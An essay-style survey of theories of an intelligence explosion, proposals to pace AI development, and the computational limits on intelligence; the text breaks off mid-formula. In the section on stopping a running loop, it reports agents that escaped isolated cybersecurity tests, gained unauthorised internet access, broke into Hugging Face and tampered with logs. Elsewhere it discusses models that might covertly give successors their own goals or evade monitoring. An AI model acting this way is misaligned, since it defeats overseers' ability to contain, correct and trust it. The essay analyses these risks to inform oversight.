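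In this account, the feedback loop runs through the development process. One system might propose a new network design, a second write the training code and a third test the result. Together they produce better versions of all three, and progress accelerates even though no system rewrites itself or plans beyond its own task. People could build systems that collectively surpass humans in every field without building a single mind that does.

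Much of today's automated research resembles Drexler's account, with many agents doing limited jobs under human direction. But AI services now tend to be adapted from a few general models, so improving one model can improve every service built on it. Customers also want agents that can work for days without instructions, which pushes developers away from bounded tasks. Drexler showed that an explosion doesn't require a single agent, but he didn't show that developers would avoid building one.

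### An explosion like a city

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, members of a research team at Google, call the single-mind picture "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through the interactions of eight billion people with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of AI agents.

They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions solve problems that no member fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, kept grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy.

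The social explanation works well for writing and law, which spread too quickly for changes in the brain to explain them, but less well for the earlier steps. The hypothesis about primates that Evans and colleagues cite links larger groups to larger brains, so social life and brains developed together. Yudkowsky notes that the human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and that telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment would achieve little. People also had to pool their knowledge because, unlike programs, they could not copy it directly.

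Evans and colleagues also cite as evidence an experiment, which two of them worked on, with the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. As these models work through a problem, they produce something like a debate between different perspectives, with questions, checks on answers and resolved disagreements. The experimenters prompted and amplified this conversation, and concluded that it causes the models' advantage on hard problems. Models rewarded only for accurate reasoning also became more conversational without being told to.

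The experiment supports the claim that arguing with itself helps a model to reason, but it doesn't show that intelligence has to be social. The models first learned from human writing, which is full of dialogue and dispute, so conversation may just be the most familiar form in which they can check their work. If a model did as well by checking and correcting its answers equally often in a format that doesn't resemble conversation, checking alone would explain the benefit. The social view is older than this evidence. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which Evans co-wrote, criticised AI developers for treating intelligence as autonomous "rather than social and relational".

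A larger problem is that the debate takes place inside one model, which has one set of weights and can have one owner. A system made of a thousand arguing voices could still act as one and outpace the rest of the world, just as a company with thousands of employees can follow a single policy. Someone could accept everything Evans and colleagues say about reasoning and still expect Bostrom's singleton, which depends on how many independent parties hold power rather than how many perspectives contribute to an answer.

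They recognise this danger and propose that AI systems with different masters check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might examine a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might review a risk assessment by a government agency's AI. But if it takes courts and auditors to keep power divided, the social nature of intelligence doesn't guarantee that division.

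### Whether many minds would be slower

Evans and colleagues don't estimate how fast an explosion involving many minds would be. Earlier, in *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) imagined a society of many kinds of intelligence, whose development would depend more on their interactions than on their individual traits. They called this process an "intelligence expansion" and used the term for both very sudden and gradual growth. They were right not to specify a speed, because the number of minds doesn't determine it.

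Suppose ten laboratories each find a different improvement every month, and each improvement makes AI research 5% more productive. Every laboratory becomes 63% more productive each month if they share everything, but only 5% if they keep their work secret. A single company employing all the same researchers could also gain 63% if they didn't duplicate one another's work. Secrecy and duplication slow progress, and both can occur with one owner or with many. Even a local explosion would involve a large population, since one company's chips could run millions of automated researchers.

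Human participation could make a bigger difference. Evans and colleagues want people to keep roles throughout the new institutions. If a human committee took two weeks to approve each improvement before anyone could build on it, at most 26 rounds would fit into a year, however capable the agents were. A single project that required human approval would face the same limit. Competing projects might face more pressure to drop the committee, in which case a plural explosion would be faster.

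### The pace of effects

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and regard advanced AI as transformative. But they argue that its effects will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by how fast capabilities improve. They say that many heads of AI companies wrongly expect superintelligence to overcome these limits, and that some of the industry's strongest critics make the same assumption. They think people who defend existing professions and rules make the opposite mistake of treating the limits as permanent.

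Medicine is their main example. Suppose it takes five years to find a new drug and eight to test it on patients. An AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from 13 years to eight, and even a far more intelligent successor could not cut it further by improving drug discovery. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a starting point and would next ask how to speed up the trials, for instance by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

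The argument develops *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet and rejected treating it as a separate species. The newer essay pays more attention to recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues take it seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is necessary because each result applies only to the models tested.

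Kapoor and colleagues' main claim is compatible with an explosion inside a laboratory, because a company could make ten years of AI progress in one while hospitals and courts changed at their usual pace. The claim is most convincing where an effect needs many people's cooperation, but some effects don't need it. Criminals need no regulator's approval to attack a computer network with AI, and new companies run largely by AI might replace slow competitors without waiting for them to adapt. A project with a decisive strategic advantage wouldn't need anyone's cooperation. Kapoor and colleagues therefore disagree with Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly about whether capability can turn into power without help from existing institutions.

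### The accounts compared

The main theories of an explosion differ on what grows and how fast. In the table, "research economists" are those who model AI progress through the returns to research effort (r).

| Account | What grows | What drives it | One or many | Shape of growth | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | a machine's ability at all intellectual work | each machine designs a better one | one machine, then its successors | very fast, with no stated curve | gains that shrink with each new design |
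| Vinge | intelligence beyond the human level | minds that test ideas far faster than people can | either | unpredictable after the singularity | forecasts that stay accurate after superhuman AI arrives |
| Kurzweil | computing power and knowledge | technology that speeds up its own development | many people merged with machines | double exponential | doubling times that stop getting shorter |
| Yudkowsky and Bostrom | one system's intelligence | the system improves itself | one, possibly a singleton | a sharp rise after a threshold | AI far above human level with several projects still close together |
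| Hanson | the capacity of the whole economy | many small innovations that spread | many | exponential, with a much shorter doubling time | one small team that outgrows the rest of the world |
| Research economists | software efficiency, and so the supply of AI labour | research gains that outpace the rising difficulty of ideas | either | accelerating if r is above 1, fading if it is below | r below 1, or a shortage of compute that stops the loop |
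| Evans and colleagues | the joint ability of people and AI agents | cooperation, competition and institutions | many | like a city, with no stated curve | a single reasoner that beats well-organised groups with the same compute |

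## Whether an intelligence explosion is inevitable

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge thought nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all. In November 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed ways to slow AI progress, which makes sense only if the outcome depends partly on what people do. Some of the disagreement comes from the word "inevitable", which can stand for three different claims:

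- The feedback loop must become strong enough to accelerate AI progress by itself.
- Someone will choose to close the loop by handing AI research over to AI.
- Nobody will be able to stop the loop once it is running.

Each claim could be true while the others are false. A company could automate all its research and still see progress slow down, because the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI labour. Governments could agree to keep people in charge of a feedback loop that would otherwise lead to an explosion. A company could also start an explosion and still be able to switch off the chips it runs on. An explosion is inevitable in the full sense only if all three claims are true.

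### The strength of the loop

Good's argument gives a reason to expect an ultraintelligent machine to design a better one, but not to expect each improvement to come sooner than the last. In 2026, a rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback loop of machines improving machines was a little over half as strong as it would need to be to keep accelerating on its own.

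Kurzweil argues from history that an intelligence explosion is inevitable. According to his law of accelerating returns, evolution uses the products of each stage to create the next, first in living things and then in technology, so progress keeps speeding up. His best evidence is the price of computing. During the twentieth century, engineers moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one technology approached its limits, another replaced it, and a dollar bought more and more computing even during the Great Depression and the world wars. Kurzweil infers that the trend doesn't depend on particular inventors, companies or governments.

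The growth in chip capacity depended on people continuing to pay for it. By Thorstad's figures, chip capacity was doubling every two years in 2014, but a research workforce the size of 1971's would have needed about 36 years to double it. In other fields, progress stopped when customers would no longer pay. Airliners reached about 900 kilometres an hour around 1960, and Concorde later flew more than twice as fast, but after it retired in 2003 passengers went back to the speeds of 1960. Aircraft show that a long rise in performance can end because customers won't pay for more, though they don't refute Kurzweil, who makes his strongest claims only about information technology.

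Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from *Superintelligence*, is the more careful claim that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Extinction, the collapse of civilisation or a permanent worldwide ban could each end that development. The conjecture also sets no date, so a civilisation that took a thousand years to reach superintelligence at a steady pace would satisfy it without an intelligence explosion. Bostrom thinks people can change the order in which technologies arrive, and he recommends delaying dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them.

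None of these arguments shows that the loop must become strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion. The conjecture gives a reason to expect superintelligence eventually, if it is possible. But the speed of the loop depends on quantities such as the returns to research effort and how much compute experiments need, which researchers have not yet measured well.

### Competition to close the loop

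Vinge argued in 1993 that progress toward superhuman intelligence would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He thought laws against such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts part of this reasoning even though he wants to slow AI development down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he argues that the chance of disaster, unlike the odds of a dice roll, depends on how carefully and how fast developers and governments proceed.

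Vinge assumes that each competitor does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. That isn't true of every technology. Biologists have known since the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 that they can clone a mammal, yet many countries banned cloning human babies and nobody is known to have produced one. These countries gave up little, however, because cloning a person brings little military or commercial advantage, whereas automated AI research could bring a very large one.

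Whether companies would hold back from such a prize depends on how dangerous they think it is. Suppose a company values winning the race at 10, a shared pause at 3 and a disaster at −20, and its only rival has agreed to pause. If the company thinks racing carries a 10% chance of disaster, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 from racing, which is more than 3, so it races. If it puts the chance at 50%, it expects −5, so it pauses. With these values, it prefers to pause once the chance of disaster exceeds about 23%. But even then it needs to know that its rival is really pausing, because otherwise it gives up the prize and still faces the danger. Fear of disaster is therefore not enough to defeat Vinge's argument, though it could be if companies had a reliable way to check on their rivals.

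Recent events show that competition doesn't always force companies to go as fast as possible. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after one of its agents broke out of an isolated training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's security and alignment, according to *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). These decisions delayed particular models, and neither company has given up automated research.

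### Withholding chips, power and money

An agreement to slow down is easier to reach among a few parties, and only a few companies can afford the chips and electricity needed to train a leading model. Governments, suppliers and investors can cut off access to both. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. The restrictions could keep the number of competitors small, but they also give China less reason to join the United States in slowing down.

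Local councils can refuse permission for data centres and investors can cancel them, which would slow the growth of compute and weaken the hardware loops. This would have much less effect on a software explosion, which would run on chips a company already owned. Cutting budgets also has a limited effect once the feedback is strong. In Solomonoff's model, even a hundredfold cut makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long. Withholding inputs therefore works best before the loop can accelerate by itself.

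An agreement among today's leading companies might not last long either. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four months. If the leading companies paused for much longer than that and nobody else did, the developers of open models could catch up, so a lasting limit would have to include them too.

### Whether an AI would build its own successor

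Whether an intelligence explosion happens might also depend on whether AI systems choose to improve themselves. The usual argument is that an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it first becomes more capable, so an AI with goals will try to improve itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib replies that this overlooks the risk to the AI. He argues that an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor that people have to fear a more capable AI, which is that it might not share their goals.

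An AI that wants to prove theorems might train a cleverer version of itself that, by accident, wants to make money instead. The first AI can't count on undoing the mistake because, as Salib points out, the successor would want to keep its own goals. The first AI might be able to stop training just before its successor's goals changed, but Salib doubts it could do this without first solving interpretability, the problem of understanding what goes on inside a neural network.

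The problem Salib describes is real. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, treats building a trustworthy successor more intelligent than oneself as hard whether the builder is a person or an AI. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) finds that when agents that don't always choose the best action can rewrite themselves, their alignment with their original goals can deteriorate exponentially. For illustration, if each rewrite preserved 95% of the alignment, only 36% would be left after 20 rewrites. But an agent that sometimes chooses badly might also misjudge this danger and rewrite itself anyway.

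Salib's argument therefore depends on whether AI can recognise the risk before it can improve itself. In an interview for the Lawfare podcast, he said that the danger of recursive self-improvement is somewhat lower if it can. An AI that could improve itself first would not be held back by a risk it had yet to recognise. Some improvements also carry little risk to an AI's goals. Running the same program on faster chips, or making it more efficient, adds AI labour without creating a new mind. And if nine AIs out of ten refused to build a successor, the tenth could still build one, so later generations would descend from the AI that cared least about preserving its goals.

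*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues the opposite, that AIs able to improve themselves probably will because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. This doesn't answer Salib's argument, since greater intelligence helps an AI achieve its goal only if the goal survives the improvement.

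A larger difficulty for Salib's argument is that people, not AI systems, currently decide when to train a successor. If a model refused to help, its developer could retrain it or use another. A model that feared replacement might also pretend to cooperate while secretly giving its successor its own goals, and Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AI could "poison" its successors in this way. Salib gives a good reason to doubt that an AI acting alone would always build a better successor, but no reason to doubt that a company could use AI to build one.

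### Stopping a loop that is already running

A company can stop an intelligence explosion on its own chips by halting the research or cutting the power. Anyone who claims that nobody could stop it therefore has to explain why people wouldn't do this in time.

An intelligence explosion might move too fast for governments to stop. In Chan and colleagues' projection, within about a year and a half of full automation, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. A legislature that then took a year to pass a law would fall about ten years of today's progress behind. The early stages could also pass unnoticed, because companies first use new models internally and an explosion might begin so slowly that it looked like ordinary progress. Chan and colleagues warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close".

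AI could also leave the computers its developer controls. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over an improvised message board, gained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with records of their actions. If more capable agents kept running elsewhere, switching off one data centre wouldn't stop them. But to train a much better successor, they would still need thousands of chips, which would be harder to find and hide than the computers needed to run a few copies.

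These dangers make a late shutdown difficult, but they don't show that an early one would fail. The arguments best support the second of the three claims, that someone will close the loop. Even that claim holds only while no one can enforce a limit on every serious competitor. The proposals of late 2026 are mostly attempts to create such a limit.

### A waiting period between generations

Amodei's proposal would lengthen the generation time. For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future AI more capable. He also wants a legal waiting period for the whole industry, which would last 60 to 90 days according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters.

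If a generation takes about three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer and a 90-day wait doubles it. The wait would matter more if the loop sped up. If AI cut the time needed to produce a new model to a week, a company could produce 52 generations a year with no wait, 17 with a 14-day wait and fewer than four with a 90-day wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks Anthropic's commitment is far too weak. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop the car. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a dangerous level of AI, the 14-day waits would add only 84 days in total. A company could also continue the self-improvement loop during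 the wait by using its previous model, or avoid the wait by improving one model in steps too small to count as a new generation.

### A cap on the models that enter the loop

In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen over time, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

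They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely possibilities. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go below an agreed value.

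Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes concluded in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that the proposal amounted to no limits at all.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on perplexity. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it therefore misses what the model later learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 predict text almost equally well, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall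 ability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a cap on perplexity would have stopped the less capable model first. Kaplan also fears that a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

Open models provide one estimate of how much a cap could slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might progress faster than that under an actual cap, since they would put more effort into the methods it didn't restrict.

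A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to every word containing a Z, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, even though it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

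Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the cap was in force. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a one-year cap would leave a threefold improvement available to any company that broke the rule or anyone who stole the methods. They still support the cap because a delay would provide more time and companies could improve the rule later, but they would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well.

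Kaplan's alternative is to track perplexity alongside a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Of these, the research speedup most directly measures the feedback loop. But it is hard to estimate, as the uncertainty about Anthropic's own productivity gains shows, and a company near a limit would have reason to report a low figure.

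### Outside checks on automated research

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast algorithms improve and how they divide spending among people, experiments and AI labour. Reporting would give outsiders better estimates of the returns to research and earlier warning of an explosion, though it wouldn't slow the loop. They also suggest limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period and working with data-centre operators on ways to cut off the loop's compute by pausing particular research workloads.

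Competition could defeat these measures by giving companies a reason to hide their progress and governments a reason to be lenient. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except one it favours. Chan's co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, but Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity, so Chan's paper doesn't commit their companies to anything.

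The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments from September 2026, addresses the decisions people make inside AI companies. Amodei says it recommended steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like that of its employees. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could warn that a company was giving AI too much control over its research, but the commitments are voluntary, so a company that feared falling behind could ignore the warning.

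Britain wants other countries to keep AI development under human control too. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced in November that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. If countries applied the oversight rules to AI research, a person would have to approve each new model before it could help build the next. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact could address the rivalry that Vinge expected to defeat any ban. But a country that secretly broke the rules could still gain a lead unless others had a way to find out what its data centres were doing. Chan and colleagues want governments to fund research on such methods now, before they need them to enforce an agreement.

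## How far intelligence could rise before it reaches a ceiling

An intelligence explosion that nobody stopped would still end when it reached some limit. The last phase Ord describes is a plateau, but his equations don't determine how high it would be. It could be just above human ability or close to the most that physics allows.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for a mathematical theory of intelligence, distinguishes two kinds of explosion in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). A speed explosion is a rapid rise in computing resources, while an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. Hutter imagines a society of software minds ("insiders") living in a simulated world and watched by ordinary people ("outsiders").

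If the computer running a simulated world became a thousand times faster, it would speed up the minds inside and their surroundings equally. The minds would notice no change within the simulation, because their clocks and conversations would speed up with them. If they looked out at the real world, they would see it slow down, with one real day lasting almost three of their years. People outside would see a thousand years of simulated history pass in one year, but the minds inside would be no more intelligent than before.

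If minds speed up but their surroundings don't, each mind has more time to think between observations and should make better decisions. If only the surroundings speed up, each mind gets more information for every decision but less time to think about it. Hutter suspects that both benefits have limits, because a mind can process only so much information and can learn only so much from a fixed amount.

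He also doubts that outsiders would recognise an intelligence explosion. At first they could record the insiders and replay the recording in slow motion, falling further behind as they watched. Later their equipment would be too slow to record at all. What they captured might look like random noise, as perfectly compressed data does. But outsiders could still judge the insiders by their results. A person can use a computer to check a proof without following its reasoning, and patients can tell whether a new drug works.

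Hutter finds it implausible that intelligence could explode on fixed computing resources, even with better algorithms. He gives little argument for this view, which would rule out a software intelligence explosion. If Forethought is right that software efficiency could rise about a trillionfold, the same chips could eventually support far more thinking than they do now.

### Whether a perfect agent sets an upper limit

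Hutter and Shane Legg had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure gives every agent a score between 0 and 1 by averaging its expected performance over all the environments it might face, with simpler environments counting for more. An idealised agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, favours the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, because it needs infinite computation.

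A top score may rule out an endless explosion, but intelligence could still rise a long way if that score is hard to reach. In a world that contained only games of noughts and crosses, an agent that had found a perfect strategy could not play any better, however fast it ran. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but that takes far more computation than any existing machine can do. A chess program can therefore keep improving for a very long time without reaching the limit.

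Even if intelligence scores have a maximum, small differences in score could have large consequences. Hutter points out that a program's score, I, could be converted to 1/(1 − I), so that 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 10, 100 and 1,000, and perfect play becomes infinite. He considers the original scale more natural for chess and doesn't count this as a real explosion. But he adds that a tiny lead on the bounded scale could decide a competition. For example, a company that estimates costs slightly better than a rival bidding for the same contracts could win nearly all the profitable ones.

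AIXI therefore doesn't show how much room there is above human intelligence. Hutter doubts that people are near the top, though he can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good reason for the series to stop at humans.

### Ord's ladder of ceilings

An explosion could end long before it produced anything like AIXI. The table lists Ord's six ceilings roughly from lowest to highest, with possible ways past each.

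| Ceiling | What holds intelligence back | Possible way past it |
|---|---|---|
| The starting system | weaknesses built into the first self-improving AI | a better starting design |
| Training data | missing information, especially knowledge that people can't put into words | new observations and practice |
| The algorithmic paradigm | the best that any neural network can do | another kind of learning system |
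| The hardware paradigm | the best that any silicon chip can do | another computing technology |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | the matter and energy within reach | expansion into space |
| Intelligence itself | the limits of even a perfect reasoner | none |

A system could stall well before the highest of these limits because its own growing complexity became a burden. For example, an AI program with 1,000 parts has about 500,000 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, and one with 2,000 parts has about 2 million. If each doubling in size doubles the work a program does but quadruples the checking it needs, maintenance could eventually take up all its effort. Ord objects that people often assume an explosion would stop only at the highest limit, and so picture its product as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

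A standard equation for growth that levels off is

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Suppose capability starts at 1, initially grows at almost 100% a year and has a ceiling, K, of 1,000. After capability has risen a hundredfold, it still grows at 90% a year, so someone who had measured the whole rise could easily miss the ceiling. Growth slows to 50% a year at a level of 500 and to 10% at 900. The Jones model of research cannot produce this plateau because progress in it may slow but never stops, which Ord attributes to the simple form of the equation. Even a reliable estimate that r is above 1 today would therefore not show how far growth could go.

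Some of these ceilings might only interrupt an explosion. An AI that had reached the limits of silicon could design a different kind of computer, but people or robots would have to build new factories, so intelligence might rise in bursts separated by years. Two explosions could also end at different levels. If one laboratory started with a design that could learn from experience and another with a design that couldn't, the second might stall even if it had more chips.

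### Prediction and experiment

Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner could lose an unbalanced game. A perfect chess player who started without a queen or rooks would probably lose to any strong opponent. A perfect reasoner also could not predict some events, because small errors grow exponentially in chaotic systems such as the weather.

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would delay the same error by about ten doublings, or 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. A more intelligent forecaster could make better use of each measurement but couldn't replace the missing precision by reasoning. Other intelligent agents can also be hard to predict, particularly if they are trying to predict the forecaster and do what it doesn't expect.

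Some knowledge also requires experiments. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50% or 51% of the time. After 100 tosses, the typical random error is five percentage points, so no statistician can reliably tell which coin it is. After 10,000 tosses, the typical error is half a point, and the one-point difference begins to show. A medical trial that looks for a small effect needs many patients for the same reason.

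Intelligence can help by finding a different experiment. Someone tossing a coin to test whether it is biased might X-ray it instead and find a heavy spot, which would make most of the tosses unnecessary. A superintelligent scientist could probably find many such shortcuts, and could learn more than people do from old data. But if two theories agree with every observation made so far, choosing between them requires a new observation. If that means waiting ten years for a drug's side effect to appear, faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait.

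### A proved floor for matrix multiplication

Some problems need a minimum amount of calculation whatever method a computer uses. One example is multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), which takes up most of the computation in neural networks.

The obvious method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. The exponent cannot fall below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers, and many researchers expected 2 to be the true minimum.

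In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication could be as low as 9/4. On 24 November it published another that the exponent could be no lower. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, explains that the second proof also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, however many additions are used.

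The obvious method of multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes a trillion multiplications, and the proved minimum for any method is 500 million. No AI, however intelligent, can therefore cut the number by more than a factor of 2,000. The practical reduction would be smaller, because methods with very low exponents tend to be faster only for enormous matrices. Maier expects no change in practical computing.

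The proof is by contradiction. If a faster method existed, it could be used to repeatedly compress a network of small calculations that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would need less computation than a minimum that OpenAI had proved separately.

The result applies to exact multiplication of arbitrary matrices through arithmetic operations. *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that nobody has proved the same minimum for circuits that work directly on bits. An AI could also get around this minimum by accepting approximate answers, using matrices that are mostly zeros, or inventing a learning system that multiplies fewer matrices.

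For some other problems, the minimum work required grows faster with the size of the problem. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes proofs that Anthropic and OpenAI released the day before the matrix result about the permanent, a number calculated from the entries of a matrix. The number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. Doubling the size of a large enough matrix therefore multiplies the work by more than a hundred, or any other fixed number.

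Unless someone has proved how many steps a problem requires, a faster method may exist. The well-known 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Experts widely believed the conjecture that no method could take substantially fewer than n² steps. One reason, according to a two-year-old draft published in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), was that many people had tried and failed to find one. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gave a method that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Ignoring constant factors, this saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers, but it disproves the conjecture.

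The same month, OpenAI disproved a more important conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis. It held that for 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, each extra variable multiplies the worst-case work by at least some fixed factor. OpenAI found an algorithm whose work grows more slowly than that. But Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that the algorithm brings nothing new for other hard problems, such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

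Experts therefore guessed too low for matrix multiplication and too high for these two problems. Human failure to find a faster method is only weak evidence about what a superintelligent AI could find, but a proof that none exists applies to every AI.

### The physical limits of computers

Hutter describes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter is turned into better and better computers. It would end with the best computer anyone could make from that matter. Physicists have calculated several limits on such a computer without knowing how to build it.

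The first concerns heat. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k_B T ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) puts the cost of a 16-bit arithmetic operation on a modern chip at about 1.5 × 10^−13 joules, enough to erase 50 million bits at Landauer's minimum. Fetching a single bit from main memory costs over 30 times as much as the operation itself.

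An arithmetic operation normally erases many bits. If it erased 1,000, chips could still become about 50,000 times as efficient before they reached the limit set by the minimum energy for erasing a bit. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Hutter cites estimates that it does the equivalent of 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, so each operation uses between 2 × 10^−15 and 2 × 10^−14 joules. That is roughly a hundredth to a tenth of what the chip uses, but still far above the minimum for erasing a bit.

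Landauer's limit applies only to computers that discard information. A circuit that computes "A and B" discards information when it outputs 0, because three different pairs of inputs give that result. A reversible computer would keep enough information to run each step backwards. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports that physicists know of no classical minimum for the energy such a computer uses. In practice it would still have to correct errors, which releases heat.

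Another limit concerns speed. The Margolus–Levitin theorem says that a physical system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to change from one state to a clearly distinguishable one, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. A computer can therefore perform at most

2E/πħ

operations a second. Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applies this to a computer that weighs one kilogram and occupies one litre. If all its mass became usable energy (E = mc²), it could do about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among more parts would not raise the total, because each part would have less energy and run more slowly.

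The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A system with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can store at most

I = 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

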